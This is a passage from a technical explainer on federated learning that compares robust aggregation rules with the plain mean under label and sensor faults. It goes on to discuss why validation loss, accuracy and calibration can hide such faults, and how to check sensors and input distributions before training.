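When the honest stations are alike, every robust rule removes the fault completely and only the plain mean has an error. With one unusual honest station, the plain mean has the smallest error, 0.029. The trimmed mean and FABA discard the honest station at 3 and keep the faulty one at 2.4, which gives errors of 0.061 and 0.067. The median and Krum ignore both stations, which gives an error of 0.111.

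### When the plain mean is the safer choice

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, prove a general result of this kind. They write of attacks, but their faulty clients follow the training protocol exactly and differ from the others only in having some or all of their labels wrong, so the mathematics covers honest mistakes too. Let f be the average loss over the honest clients and fₖ the loss that client k computes from its own records. Three quantities then matter:

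- δ (delta), the share of clients that are faulty
- ξ (xi), the heterogeneity, which is the largest distance ‖∇fₖ(w) − ∇f(w)‖ for any honest client k at any weights w
- A, the disturbance, which is the largest such distance for any faulty client

In the second column of the table, δ is 0.1, ξ is 3 − 2.111 = 0.889 and A is 2.4 − 2.111 = 0.289. The unusual station is about three times as far from the honest average as the faulty one.

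The plain mean gives faulty updates a total weight of δ, so it misses the honest average by at most δA. For the stations, this is 0.1 × 0.289, the 0.029 found above. For a robust aggregator, Peng and colleagues define a constant ρ (rho) such that the rule misses the honest average by at most ρξ. The bound depends on the heterogeneity ξ because a rule that removes outliers may remove honest updates, and removing them shifts the result more the farther out they are. No rule of this kind works if half the clients are faulty. Below that share, every rule's ρ is at least the smaller of δ/(1 − 2δ) and 1, which is 0.125 at δ = 0.1.

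These misses accumulate over training. Peng and colleagues measure the result by the squared length of the honest gradient ∇f, averaged over the rounds. This length is zero where the honest clients' gradients cancel. After many rounds, the error that more training cannot remove is at most 15ρ²ξ² for a robust aggregator and 15δ²A² for the plain mean. If one client in ten is faulty and A is less than 1.25ξ, the plain mean therefore has a better guarantee than any robust rule can have under this definition. If the honest clients are nearly identical, ξ is close to zero and the robust rules have the better guarantee.

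**How large the disturbance can get.** Under the Byzantine model A has no limit, but with wrong labels it can have one. For softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to K classes, with inputs that are never negative (such as pixel values), Peng and colleagues show that

A ≤ 2√K · maxₖ ‖āₖ‖

where āₖ is the average input at client k. A label affects the gradient through a coefficient between −1 and 1, so the gradient for one class is never longer than the average input. For K classes together it is at most √K times as long, and the distance between two such gradients is at most twice that.

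The same expression bounds ξ. If each honest client also holds a single class that no other honest client has, ξ cannot be small. With nine honest clients and ten classes, ξ is at least 0.8 times the length of the longest average input, while A is at most 6.3 times that length if the clients' inputs are of similar size. A and ξ are then "of the same order", as the theory requires, but A could still be almost eight times ξ, well above 1.25, so these bounds alone don't show that the mean does better. But in the experiments with one class per client, the measured values of A and ξ were close.

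The argument applies to labels and does not automatically extend to sensors. If a detector doubles every pixel value, that client's share of the bound also doubles. The station model uses squared error, so its gradient has no upper limit.

Peng and colleagues also prove that any algorithm that doesn't know which clients are faulty has, in some situation, an error of at least the order of δ² · min(A², ξ²). The proof makes the indistinguishability argument quantitative. For example, nine of ten clients might send the same update while the tenth sends a different one. If the tenth client is faulty, the right gradient is the update from the other nine. But the tenth could be honest and one of the nine faulty, with wrong labels that happen to make its update match the other eight. The right gradient is then eight parts the common update and one part the tenth client's.

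The server receives the same ten updates in both worlds, so it takes the same step. The honest gradients in the two worlds are a distance δc apart, where c is the smaller of A and ξ. Wherever the model ends up, the honest gradient therefore has a length of at least δc/2 in at least one world. Peng and colleagues square this bound and average over the rounds to get a minimum error of δ²c²/8. In the world where the odd client is honest, a rule that removes outliers removes that client and keeps the faulty one.

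When A and ξ are of the same order, the errors grow as follows. The numerical columns leave out all constants.

| Aggregator | Order of the error | At δ = 0.1 | At δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | δ²ξ² / (1 − 2δ)² | 0.016 ξ² | 0.56 ξ² |
| Centred clipping | δξ² | 0.1 ξ² | 0.3 ξ² |
| FABA | δ²ξ² / (1 − 3δ)² | 0.020 ξ² | 9 ξ² |
| Plain mean | δ²ξ² | 0.01 ξ² | 0.09 ξ² |
| Lower bound | δ²ξ² | 0.01 ξ² | 0.09 ξ² |

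At δ = 0.1, the trimmed mean, FABA and the plain mean differ by at most a factor of about two, which is too little to choose between them when the constants are missing. The differences become serious as the share of faulty clients grows, because FABA's guarantee fails when that share reaches a third and the trimmed mean's fails when it reaches a half.

The constants can also change the ranking. With the constants from the proofs included, the guarantees for ten clients, one of them faulty, and a model with many weights are 1.27 × 15ξ² for the trimmed mean, 2.4 × 15ξ² for centred clipping, 0.082 × 15ξ² for FABA and 0.01 × 15A² for the plain mean. FABA now has a much better guarantee than the trimmed mean. If A equals ξ, the plain mean's guarantee is still 120 times the proven minimum. Peng and colleagues call the plain mean "order-optimal", which means only that its error grows at the best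 possible rate, so a better rule could still exist.

An operator applying the theory would also need A and ξ, and computing either requires knowing which clients are honest.

### Tests with one mislabelled client in ten

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 with ten clients, one of which had wrong labels. They divided the images among the clients at random, moderately unevenly, or with one class per client. The faulty client either changed each label b to 9 − b, much as a systematic coding error might, or gave each image the label to which the current model assigned the lowest probability, which only an attacker would do.

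With softmax regression and a random division, the robust rules stayed close to the accuracy of training without faults, while the plain mean fell visibly below it. FABA and LFighter did best under the moderately uneven division. With one class per client, every method fell short of fault-free training, and the plain mean came closest. Some shortfall was unavoidable there because the mislabelled client held all the examples of its digit, so no other client could supply correct ones.

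With neural networks and one class per client, the plain mean again performed best and the trimmed mean failed. When the data was divided among clients at random, nearly all the methods, including the mean, came close to fault-free training.

Another experiment with a small neural network on MNIST varied how the data was divided among clients and what share of its labels the faulty client got wrong. At an evenness setting of 5, all clients have a similar mix of digits, and at 0.01 most clients have very few of the ten digits. The table shows some of the accuracies, in per cent.

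| Evenness | Wrong labels at the faulty client | Plain mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 94.4 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| 5 | 100% | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 94.1 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| 0.1 | 40% | 94.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 89.4 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
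| 0.01 | 40% | 94.2 | 91.4 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 78.6 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

The paper's title overstates these results. At an evenness of 0.1, LFighter and FABA beat the plain mean by 11 percentage points when the faulty client mislabelled everything. At 0.03, LFighter's result rose from 83.1% to 94.0% as the share of wrong labels went from 80% to 100%. The most likely reason is that a completely mislabelled client stands out from the honest clients, so the rule starts to remove it instead of one of them.

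A client with 40% of its labels wrong is a more plausible accident. In that case, the plain mean did better than every robust rule in both of the uneven divisions shown, and almost as well as it did with no wrong labels.

The results change when many clients are faulty. Eslami Abyane and colleagues trained models with 100 clients, half of which had random labels. Federated averaging lost 39 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 21 on Fashion-MNIST, averaged over several divisions of the data. When half of the clients had noisy images instead, it lost 6 and 3 points. The researchers found no aggregator that was best against every attack and on every dataset.

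### Where outlier tests work

The strongest evidence for detection by outlier test comes from experiments on clients with similar data and severe faults. Konstantin and colleagues tested ASMR on 100,000 images of colorectal cancer tissue, which the model had to sort into nine classes. They divided the training images randomly and equally among ten clients. Unreliable clients trained on images with simulated artefacts, such as grease spots or blood cells covering the tissue. The researchers chose artefacts strong enough to lower the shared model's performance by 50 to 60% if the affected updates stayed in.

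In one set-up, three clients were faulty in every round. In the other, four clients each had a 75% chance of being faulty in any round, so the number of faulty clients varied but averaged three. The comparison included multi-Krum, DnC (which looks for outliers along the main directions of variation) and CFL (which clusters the clients). Konstantin and colleagues set multi-Krum and DnC to remove three clients per round.

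| Rule | Three faulty: caught / honest updates removed / accuracy | Number varies: caught / honest updates removed / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ASMR | 100% / 0% / 93.1% | 100% / 0% / 93.4% |
| CFL | 100% / 0% / 92.9% | 100% / 0.5% / 93.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 100% / 0% / 93.1% | 83.3% / 7.1% / 62.1% |
| DnC | 90.8% / 3.9% / 80.0% | 77.1% / 7.8% / 77.2% |

ASMR detected every faulty client and wrongly excluded none, without knowing how many were faulty. The results for multi-Krum show how much that matters. All four unreliable clients are faulty at once in about 32% of rounds, and a rule that removes exactly three must then let at least one through. This is almost certain to happen at least once over the 12 rounds of training.

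Konstantin and colleagues tested ASMR on a mix of artefacts and two kinds of deliberate attack. With a fixed number of faulty clients, it caught 95.6% of the faulty updates and wrongly removed 0.6% of the honest ones. With a varying number, it caught 98% and wrongly removed 4%. Multi-Krum did slightly better when the number was fixed, because it was given that number in advance.

However, the researchers divided the images at random, which made the honest clients nearly identical. In Peng and colleagues' terms, ξ was small and A was large, and theory also favours robust rules under those conditions. Konstantin and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset was homogeneous and call for tests on heterogeneous data. They also didn't test wrong labels or mild faults such as a slightly wrong gain, which would be harder to detect than a grease spot over the tissue.

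*Don't Reach for the Stars* (Konstantin and Mukhopadhyay, 2025) later tested ASMR on clients that do differ. Five hospitals supplied tissue images for a model that had to recognise tumours, and two used a different imaging protocol from the other three. When one hospital added random noise to its update, average accuracy was 54.3% under ASMR and 58.8% under the plain mean, while guessing would give about 50%. Both figures varied so much across runs and hospitals that the difference between them means little. The plain mean did no better than ASMR when the faulty hospital reversed its update or sent random weights. The differences between the hospitals may therefore have contributed as much to the low accuracy as the outlier test did.

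On the same task, Krum reached exactly 80.2% under all three types of fault, and exactly 77.5% under all three when two hospitals were faulty. Most likely, Krum kept choosing the same hospital's update, so one hospital effectively trained the model alone. That would avoid the faults but lose most of the benefit of training together. On a handwriting task with eight clients, each with its own set of writers, Krum reached 68.6% when one client added noise, compared with 86.1% for ASMR and 86.0% for the plain mean. These experiments corrupted the updates directly instead of the data, so they are better evidence about legitimate differences between clients than about sensor or label faults.

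### The cost of excluding an honest client

Peng and colleagues' results without any wrong labels show most clearly how much accuracy robust aggregation can lose when there is no fault to protect against. When the digits were divided most unevenly among ten honest clients, the trimmed mean reached 80.1% accuracy and the plain mean 94.6%. FABA and LFighter each scored about 8 points below the plain mean. When the clients had similar mixes of digits, the loss was at most about half a point. Eslami Abyane and colleagues likewise report that Krum does worse than other aggregators on uneven data when every client is honest.

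Such losses mainly affect people whose data are rare. In the mammography project, the institution with almost no images in category (b) and the smallest institution might both look like outliers. If a server excludes the only hospital that screens younger women, the shared model may fail on those patients everywhere.

Exclusion can also reinforce itself. When no station is faulty and the server includes the unusual monitoring station, the weight settles at 2.111 and that station's gradient is −0.889. If the server excludes it, the weight settles at 2, the excluded station's gradient becomes −1, and the other stations' gradients shrink to zero. The excluded station then looks even more unusual, so the same test will exclude it again in the next round.

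Most exclusions can be wrong even when a test has a low error rate. Suppose 100 hospitals train together and two of them are faulty. The test catches 98% of faulty updates and wrongly flags 4% of honest ones, as ASMR did in its mixed test with a varying number of faults. In an average round, it flags about two faulty hospitals and four honest ones. The share of false alarms will probably be higher if the honest hospitals' data vary as much as real hospitals' data do, because the 4% comes from clients with nearly identical data.

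With few enough clients, the server can use the outlier score to decide which hospital to call, and keep that hospital's update in the average until someone has checked the images. Waiting can also harm the model, but Peng and colleagues' tests suggest that the harm is often small when only one client in ten is mislabelled. At 40% wrong labels, the plain mean lost less than half a point in the uneven divisions shown above, while removing outliers lost up to 14 points even when no client was mislabelled.

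## Why loss and accuracy can look healthy

An operator who can't tell from the updates whether a hospital's labels are wrong might instead monitor the shared model, usually through its accuracy and loss. Accuracy is the share of examples the model classifies correctly, and loss is the error that training tries to reduce. Clients or the server compute both on validation or test data that training doesn't use, to estimate how the model will do on new cases. Both measures can hold steady, or even improve, while the model gets worse.

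### Validation labels with the same errors

Clients usually set aside part of their own records for validation, so a fault in the records affects both the training and validation data. Suppose a hospital follows a mistaken rule that puts 10% of its mammograms in the wrong density category. On these labels, a model that grades every image correctly scores 90%, and a model that has learned the mistaken rule scores 100%. Choosing between them by validation accuracy would therefore select the model that repeats the hospital's errors.

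Validation loss can mislead in the same way. When one of the ten monitoring stations records asthma counts 20% too high, training settles at a weight of 2.04 instead of the true 2. At 2.04, half the squared error is 0.0008 at each correct station and 0.0648 at the faulty one, for an average of 0.0072. At the true weight, it is zero at the nine correct stations and 0.08 at the faulty one, so the average is higher, at 0.0080.

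Independent errors distort the measurement less. In a task with two classes, let a be the model's true accuracy and e the chance that a validation label is wrong. The model agrees with the recorded label when both are right or both are wrong, so the measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With a = 0.95 and e = 0.10, this is 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. A model with a true accuracy of 90% would have a measured accuracy of 82%. The better model still scores higher, but by four points instead of five.

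Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, give the general version for c classes. If a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes, a model with true error rate R has a measured error rate of

R · (1 − ce/(c − 1)) + e

They also prove that this is the only kind of label error that never changes which model ranks best, whatever the data and models, and that this holds only while the correct label remains the most common one. In one of their tests, 42% of labels were wrong and the errors occurred between particular pairs of classes. The decision tree with the best measured accuracy had a true accuracy 18% below that of the best tree available.

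Toner and Storkey used validation accuracy to decide when to stop training neural networks, and compared wrong validation labels with correct ones on ten datasets and six loss functions. In 93% of these settings, the wrong labels led to a model about as good as the correct labels did. The results differed once errors became so common that the correct label was no longer the most frequent.

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, likewise defend the use of imperfect validation labels. They prove that if errors depend only on an example's true class, and the correct label is the most common one in each class, no model can score above 1 − e, the score of a perfect model. The hospital's mistaken rule breaks the first condition because its errors depend on details of the image. A model can therefore score above 90%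 by learning which images the staff will mislabel.

Real label errors are often systematic. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten widely used test sets and had people check the suspect labels. They estimate that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average, and about 6% in ImageNet. Most of the errors they confirmed were systematic.

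The researchers compared 34 ImageNet models on only the photographs whose labels had a clear correction. A large network called NASNet ranked first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last place to first. Correcting the labels barely changed the ranking on the whole test set, because these photographs made up only 2.9% of it. But if their share reached about 9%, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. An operator would need an independent label audit to discover such a change in ranking.

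### Averages that hide local harm

Even with correct test labels, overall accuracy falls only slightly if the fault affects few of the test examples. Overall accuracy is the average of each class's recall (the share of that class the model identifies correctly), weighted by its share of the test set. If a class makes up 4% of the test set and its recall falls from 90% to 60% while recall for the other classes stays the same, overall accuracy falls by 0.04 × 30 = 1.2 percentage points.

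In a test set of 1,000 mammograms, one class has 40 images, and the model now gets 24 of them right instead of 36. Those 12 extra errors lower overall accuracy by only 1.2 points. An accuracy of about 90% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of roughly one point, so a fall of that size between two such test sets could easily be chance. If accuracy on the other 960 images rises by 1.25 points as training continues, the gain cancels the fall and overall accuracy doesn't change.

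Pooling results from several sites has the same effect. The smallest hospital in the mammography project held 4% of the training images. If it had the same share of the test images, a 30-point fall in accuracy there would also lower the pooled accuracy by 1.2 points.

Accuracy also doesn't show how many individual answers have changed. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) trained a model on one computer, without clients, to answer multiple-choice questions about short messages, such as which department should handle a customer's request. When they replaced about 10% of the training labels at random, accuracy on 1,065 test items went from 86.9% to 86.7%, but 3.7% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.5% from wrong to right.

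Two models that Khan and Misri trained on correct data with different random seeds disagreed on 9.5% of items on average. A smaller share, 8.1%, changed after the label errors, so the changed answers alone are not a warning sign. The result for 10% wrong labels comes from a single run, and the researchers calculate that it is compatible with a true loss of up to 1.7 points.

### Conditions missing from the server's test set

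The server may have its own test set with carefully checked labels. Its accuracy is then

Σ qₛ · aₛ

where qₛ is the share of the test set that comes from condition s (a make of detector, say) and aₛ is the model's accuracy under that condition. If qₛ is zero, aₛ can fall to any value without changing the result.

Suppose 20% of the hospitals' mammograms come from a make of detector that is missing from the server's test set. A faulty software release lowers the model's accuracy on those images from 90% to 70%, while accuracy on the rest stays at 90%. Average accuracy at the hospitals falls to 86%, but the server still measures 90%.

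The monitoring station with a gain of 1.2 causes a similar problem. Testing the model on a server's accurate pollution readings would reveal its small error for the other stations, but not the much larger error at the faulty station, because none of the test readings come from that sensor.

The server often cannot learn which conditions it lacks. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025) argues that federated learning prevents inferences about local datasets by design, which makes their biases hard to identify or correct. The design also rules out methods that trace predictions to particular training examples. Clients could still report their detector models and software versions without sharing images, although competing manufacturers might refuse.

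In Khan and Misri's experiment, one language model wrote the training rows, the test items and the labels for both. The 86.9% therefore measures agreement with that model on the kind of messages it writes, and could be too high for messages from real customers. A larger test set from the same source wouldn't fix this.

### Results by class, by site and by confidence

Breaking accuracy down by class or task takes little work and makes it much easier to see a drop that the overall figure dilutes. Khan and Misri's overall accuracy of 86.9% combined 74.5% on sorting messages in several languages with at least 89% on each of the other six tasks. The same breakdown would reveal the 30-point fall in recall described above, though with only 40 images the new recall of 60% has a standard error of about 8 points.

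But recall depends on the recorded labels, and errors in them can make the wrong class look suspect. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have dense breasts, and staff record 30% of those cases as not dense. Out of 100 images, they record 35 as dense and 65 as not dense, and 15 of the 65 are really dense. A perfect model then has a recall of 100% for "dense" and only 50/65, or 77%, for "not dense". It looks worse on the class that the staff always grade correctly. If the errors follow a visible pattern and the model learns it, recall reaches 100% for both classes and no longer shows the errors.

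Per-site results identify a client whose records disagree with the shared model, but those records may be correct. In the earlier case, one station has asthma counts 20% too high, and another serves an older population with a true weight of 3. The pooled weight is 2.14, and each station's loss on its own records is as follows.

| Station | Best weight on its own records | Loss at 2.14 |
|---|---|---|
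| Each of the eight ordinary stations | 2 | 0.010 |
| Faulty counts | 2.4 | 0.034 |
| Older population, correct records | 3 | 0.370 |

The station without the fault has eleven times the loss of the faulty one, so an operator who investigated only the highest loss would contact the wrong station first.

**Calibration** compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model is 90% confident, it is right about 90% of the time. Random label errors tend to make a model underconfident, so a change in calibration can be a warning even when accuracy holds up.

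Expected calibration error, the usual summary of calibration, can hide a shift from overconfidence to underconfidence. It groups answers by confidence and averages the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, so it doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low. In Khan and Misri's experiment, it was 7.0% with correct training labels and 6.4% with about 10% of them wrong, but average confidence moved from 6.6 points above accuracy to 4.6 points below it. With 20% of labels swapped for an easily confused alternative, calibration error was 8.9% and average confidence was 7.2 points below accuracy. Operators should therefore also track the signed difference between average confidence and accuracy.

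Part of this effect may come from Khan and Misri's training program adjusting confidence levels on a held-back slice of the same faulty labels, while their test labels had none of the added errors. If a client's validation labels are wrong at the same rate as its training labels, even the signed difference can fail. A model that learns from labels with 10% random errors will give 90% confidence on clear cases, and the validation labels will agree with it 90% of the time. Calibration then looks perfect, although the model is right on nearly all of those cases.

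### Changes inside the model

Brunner and Montuoro looked for changes in a client's data that validation loss doesn't show. They considered a manufacturer that spies on a competitor by studying the shared model, but an auditor could use the same measurements.

They first trained a single network on 6,700 handwritten digits from MNIST, about half of them even. At epoch 11 of 20, they switched to data with an 80–20 split between even and odd digits. The validation loss did not show the switch. They also compared the network's weights, gradients and internal representations (its layers' outputs for a fixed set of images) from one epoch to the next. All three showed the change, though the weights were less sensitive.

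The federated experiments added Fashion-MNIST and Census, a dataset on adults' incomes. The observing client receives only the shared model, so it subtracts its own contribution and estimates the gradient from the difference between successive models. In tests with two clients, Brunner and Montuoro changed the other client's class ratio by different amounts. They extended each measure's recent trend in a straight line and recorded how far the next value was from that line. They then tested one fixed shift per dataset with 2, 3, 5 and 10 clients.

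| Dataset | Validation loss with two clients | Measure highlighted with two clients | Fixed shift with more clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Moved noticeably only in severe shifts | Gradients | About 50–50 to 70–30 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Moved noticeably only in severe shifts | Gradients | About 50–50 to 70–30 |
| Census | Moved slightly even in subtle shifts | Internal representations | To 60–40, relative to an already uneven ratio |

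The fixed shifts were visible at every number of clients tested. In the run with ten clients, however, three clients shifted at once, while only one did in the other runs. Brunner and Montuoro don't expect the method to work with thousands of clients, because the other clients' contributions would dilute the change. A server that receives each update separately would avoid this dilution.

A likely reason the loss didn't move is that a larger share of even digits doesn't change what any digit looks like. The model's answers stay correct, but the mix of examples moves its weights in a slightly different direction.

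These results show that the measures are sensitive, but they don't include a false alarm rate. Each result is an average of three runs, and the researchers didn't set an alarm threshold. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a subtle shift sometimes produced a larger signal than a severe one, so the signal's size is a poor guide to how serious the change is.

All the tests also involved label shift, which a model should usually learn from. Brunner and Montuoro left out concept drift because they argued that it makes performance poor for every client and is therefore easy to detect. That may be true when clients conflict severely, but the earlier mislabelling tests showed that a client with many wrong labels can leave the shared model's accuracy almost unchanged.

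### Finding the feature that changed

When the loss does rise, it doesn't reveal the cause. Jagtani, Ropinski and Kasneci, in *Explainable Federated Learning*, address this with SAGE, a method that divides a model's performance among its input features. Each client hides some features by replacing their values with values from other records, and measures how much the loss rises. It repeats this for many combinations of features to estimate each one's contribution φⱼ (phi). The contributions satisfy

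Σⱼ φⱼ = L_hidden − L_model

where L_hidden is the loss with every feature hidden and L_model is the ordinary loss. If one contribution rises by 0.1, another falls by 0.1 and L_hidden stays the same, the ordinary loss doesn't change.

In a demonstration on synthetic data, salary was irrelevant to the correct answer until round 20 and important afterwards. The loss curve showed the change in performance, but only the feature attributions showed that salary was the cause. Averaging attributions over clients can hide such a change. In another synthetic dataset, a feature's contribution rose at clients whose data had changed and fell at the others, so its average stayed level.

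For detection, Jagtani and colleagues therefore compare the whole spread of client losses in each round with the spread in recent rounds. They tested this on six datasets with 4 to 10 clients, mostly by adding noise to one feature, and ran each test five times. The method's average F1 score was 0.97, with a delay of 1.9 rounds. The best of four standard detectors that tracked only the average loss scored 0.78, with a delay of 3.0 rounds.

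One way to find the feature responsible for an alarm is to rank features by how much their average contribution, measured with SAGE, has changed. In tests, this ranking scored 0.81 on average, where 1 means the responsible feature came first and 0.5 means it came second, but it scored only 0.33 on a credit-risk dataset. Ranking features by the change in the whole spread of their contributions across clients averaged 0.66. It also did worse than SAGE on the dataset where opposite changes had cancelled in the mean, scoring 0.47 compared with 0.64, so the cancelling was a poor guide to which ranking works better.

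The alarm can start only in a round when the average loss rises, which is meant to prevent false alarms. Brunner and Montuoro found shifts that did not move the loss. Such shifts might never set off the alarm, so no one would compute the attributions. Each client also tests the model on its own records, so a fault that the model has already learned may not raise the loss.

*Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026) proposes the Explanation Drift Index, which compares explanations directly and so doesn't depend on a rise in the loss. It measures how far each client's explanation for each class is from a shared reference, then averages these distances. With ten clients and ten classes, a change at one client in one class has a weight of only 1% in the average, so an operator would also need to look at the individual distances.

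### When a faulty client's loss does rise

A dental study provides evidence that loss can expose a faulty client. In *Impact of Labeling Inaccuracy and Image Noise on Tooth Segmentation*, Rubak, Naveed and colleagues (2025) trained a model to outline teeth on panoramic X-rays. They randomly divided images from six institutions among five clients, giving each 331 images for training and 41 for validation. In one experiment, they enlarged the tooth outlines at one client by a random amount and omitted one tooth's outline in about 10% of its images. In another, they added random noise to that client's images.

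In both experiments, the faulty client had a higher training loss than the others and converged more slowly. Rubak and colleagues suggest flagging any client whose training loss exceeds the median by a set amount. They call the signal reliable, but they deliberately exaggerated the faults and didn't test a threshold. Dividing the data randomly also made the honest clients much more alike than real clinics would be.

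The faulty client's validation loss looked like the other clients', even though its validation data had the same fault. Rubak and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation may be the reason, but say the cause needs further study. Batch normalisation rescales signals inside the network using the current batch during training and stored averages during validation. It seems to explain the result better for noisy images than for wrong outlines, because the outlines never pass through the normalisation layers.

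The shared model's test results also depend heavily on the choice of measure. The Dice score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the predicted and true areas overlap. The surface distance is the average gap between their outlines, in pixels.

| Training data | Median Dice score | Median surface distance |
|---|---|---|
| No faults | 0.9489 | 1.33 |
| Wrong outlines at one client | 0.9488 | 1.46 |
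| Noisy images at one client | 0.9485 | 1.31 |
| Faulty client left out | 0.9479 | 1.33 |

When the outlines were wrong, the median Dice score barely changed, but the surface distance rose by 10%. Enlarged outlines mainly affect the edges of the teeth, which make up a small part of the total area.

The randomness of the faults probably helped to expose them. A network can't predict from an X-ray how much an outline was enlarged or which tooth is missing, so some of the loss remains however well it learns. The same is true of random flips in a two-class task. With an error rate of 10%, a model that gives the best possible probabilities still has an average cross-entropy loss of

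−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.325

even when every image is clear. If a client instead swapped the two classes every time, a model trained on its data could bring the loss to zero.

Long training can also remove the high loss caused by random label errors. Chen and colleagues note that a neural network can fit every label in a limited training set, including the wrong ones. Its training accuracy is then 100%, although its accuracy measured against the correct labels may be only about 1 − e, where e is the fraction of wrong labels. The high loss at a faulty client is therefore easiest to see before the network memorises the errors.

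For systematic errors, it matters more when the loss is measured within each round. The station with inflated asthma counts has a loss of 0.0648 when it receives the shared weight of 2.04, but a loss of zero if it then trains to its own best weight of 2.4. A client's final loss doesn't show its conflict with the other stations, so the server should also collect the shared model's loss before local training begins.

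That first loss is useful only if most other clients have sound data. If most stations are of one make, and all stations of that make inflate their counts, the shared weight moves close to 2.4 and the stations with correct counts have the higher losses. A client's own history can help when a fault begins partway through training, since the client's loss should jump in that round. But the loss may also jump because a hospital starts to see different patients or a processor is faulty, and a client whose detector was wrong from the first round has no earlier record to compare with.

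## Checking sensors and labels before training

The client has the sensor, the raw readings and the staff who assign the labels, so it can look directly for faults that the server can only infer. It should start with the sensor, because wrong readings also distort the later checks on inputs and class proportions. The client can test the sensor by measuring something whose true value is known, even if the sensor has been wrong since the first round.

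### Sensors

The simplest checks test only whether a reading is possible. Software can reject values outside a plausible range, flag a sensor that repeats one number for hours, and compare the recorded unit with the unit specified for the model's input. These checks catch a broken cable or a misplaced decimal point, but they usually miss a wrong gain.

Suppose one of the monitoring stations measures nitrogen dioxide. True levels run from 5 to 60 parts per billion (ppb), and the range check accepts anything from 0 to 200. With a gain of 1.2, the station records 6 to 72 ppb, so every reading passes. A technician then feeds the sensor clean air, which it reads as 0, and a gas containing 100 ppb, which it reads as 120. If the supplier guarantees the gas to within 2 ppb and the sensor's noise is about 1 ppb, the 20 ppb error is too large to come from either.

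The technician needs both gases because a sensor has two unknowns:

reading = gain × true value + offset

Here the gain is (120 − 0) / (100 − 0) = 1.2 and the offset is 0. A sensor with a correct gain and an offset of 20 would also read 120 on the 100 ppb gas, but it would read 20 in clean air. Measuring a third gas in the middle of the range would test whether a straight line describes the sensor's response.

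The technician should read the result from the training records rather than from the instrument's display. At 25 °C, 1 ppb of nitrogen dioxide is about 1.88 micrograms per cubic metre. If the export software writes micrograms into a column meant for ppb, the display is correct but the values in the training data are 1.88 times what they should be. The recorded values run from about 9 to 113, so they also pass the range check. In mammography, the standard is a phantom, a plastic block of known thickness and composition. Sending its image through the whole export process would also expose a bug that inverts the pixels.

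If nobody can bring a standard to the sensor, the client can place a trusted sensor beside it and fit a line to the paired readings. The slope estimates the gain. Correlation can't reveal a gain error, because multiplying every reading by 1.2 leaves the correlation unchanged. The trusted sensor should be of a different type or recently calibrated, because sensors of the same type can share an error. The year-old PurpleAir monitors described earlier, for example, agreed almost perfectly with one another but much less well with the reference.

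Noise in the trusted sensor makes the gain look smaller than it is. If true levels vary with a standard deviation of 15 ppb and the trusted sensor adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 ppb, the fitted slope is 225 / (225 + 25) = 0.9 times the true gain. A gain of 1.2 then appears as 1.08, which a technician might accept. Comparing daily averages instead of single readings reduces this effect.

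Each calibration should leave a record of the date, the software version, and the sensor's readings before and after adjustment. The reading before adjustment matters most for training, because it shows how wrong the existing data may be. Suppose a sensor passes in March and reads 20% high in June. If it drifted steadily, the readings from mid-April were about 10% high. If a part failed suddenly, the readings before the failure are accurate and the later ones are 20% high. The calibration record doesn't distinguish these cases, but comparing readings from different weeks might.

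### Inputs

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several such tests for detecting changes in a model's inputs. They test the hypothesis that p(x) = q(x), where p is the distribution of the earlier inputs and q is the distribution of the new ones.

For a single quantity, the usual choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Let F(z) be the share of readings at or below z. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares at any z:

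Z = max |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|

Suppose nitrogen dioxide readings follow a bell curve with a mean of 30 ppb and a standard deviation of 10 ppb. A gain of 1.2 raises these to 36 and 12. At about 36 ppb, 73% of the old readings but only 50% of the new ones lie below, and this is the largest gap between the two distributions, so Z is 0.23. With n independent readings in each sample, the threshold for significance at the 5% level is roughly 1.36 × √(2/n), which falls to 0.23 when n is about 73. Consecutive hourly readings tend to be similar, so a real station would need more.

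The test is much weaker if the client normalises the data first. When the station subtracts its own mean from each sample, the largest gap falls to 0.044, and the test needs about 1,900 readings to reach the threshold. Dividing by the sample's own standard deviation removes the gap. The client should therefore test the raw readings.

An image has too many pixels for one such test. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole inputs, using a kernel κ (kappa), a function that is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. The estimate is

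MMD² = average κ within the old sample + average κ within the new sample − 2 × average κ between the samples

If both samples come from the same distribution, an old image resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, and the sum is close to zero. To test whether a larger value could be due to chance, the client pools the two samples, splits the pool at random many times, and counts how often the splits give a value at least as large.

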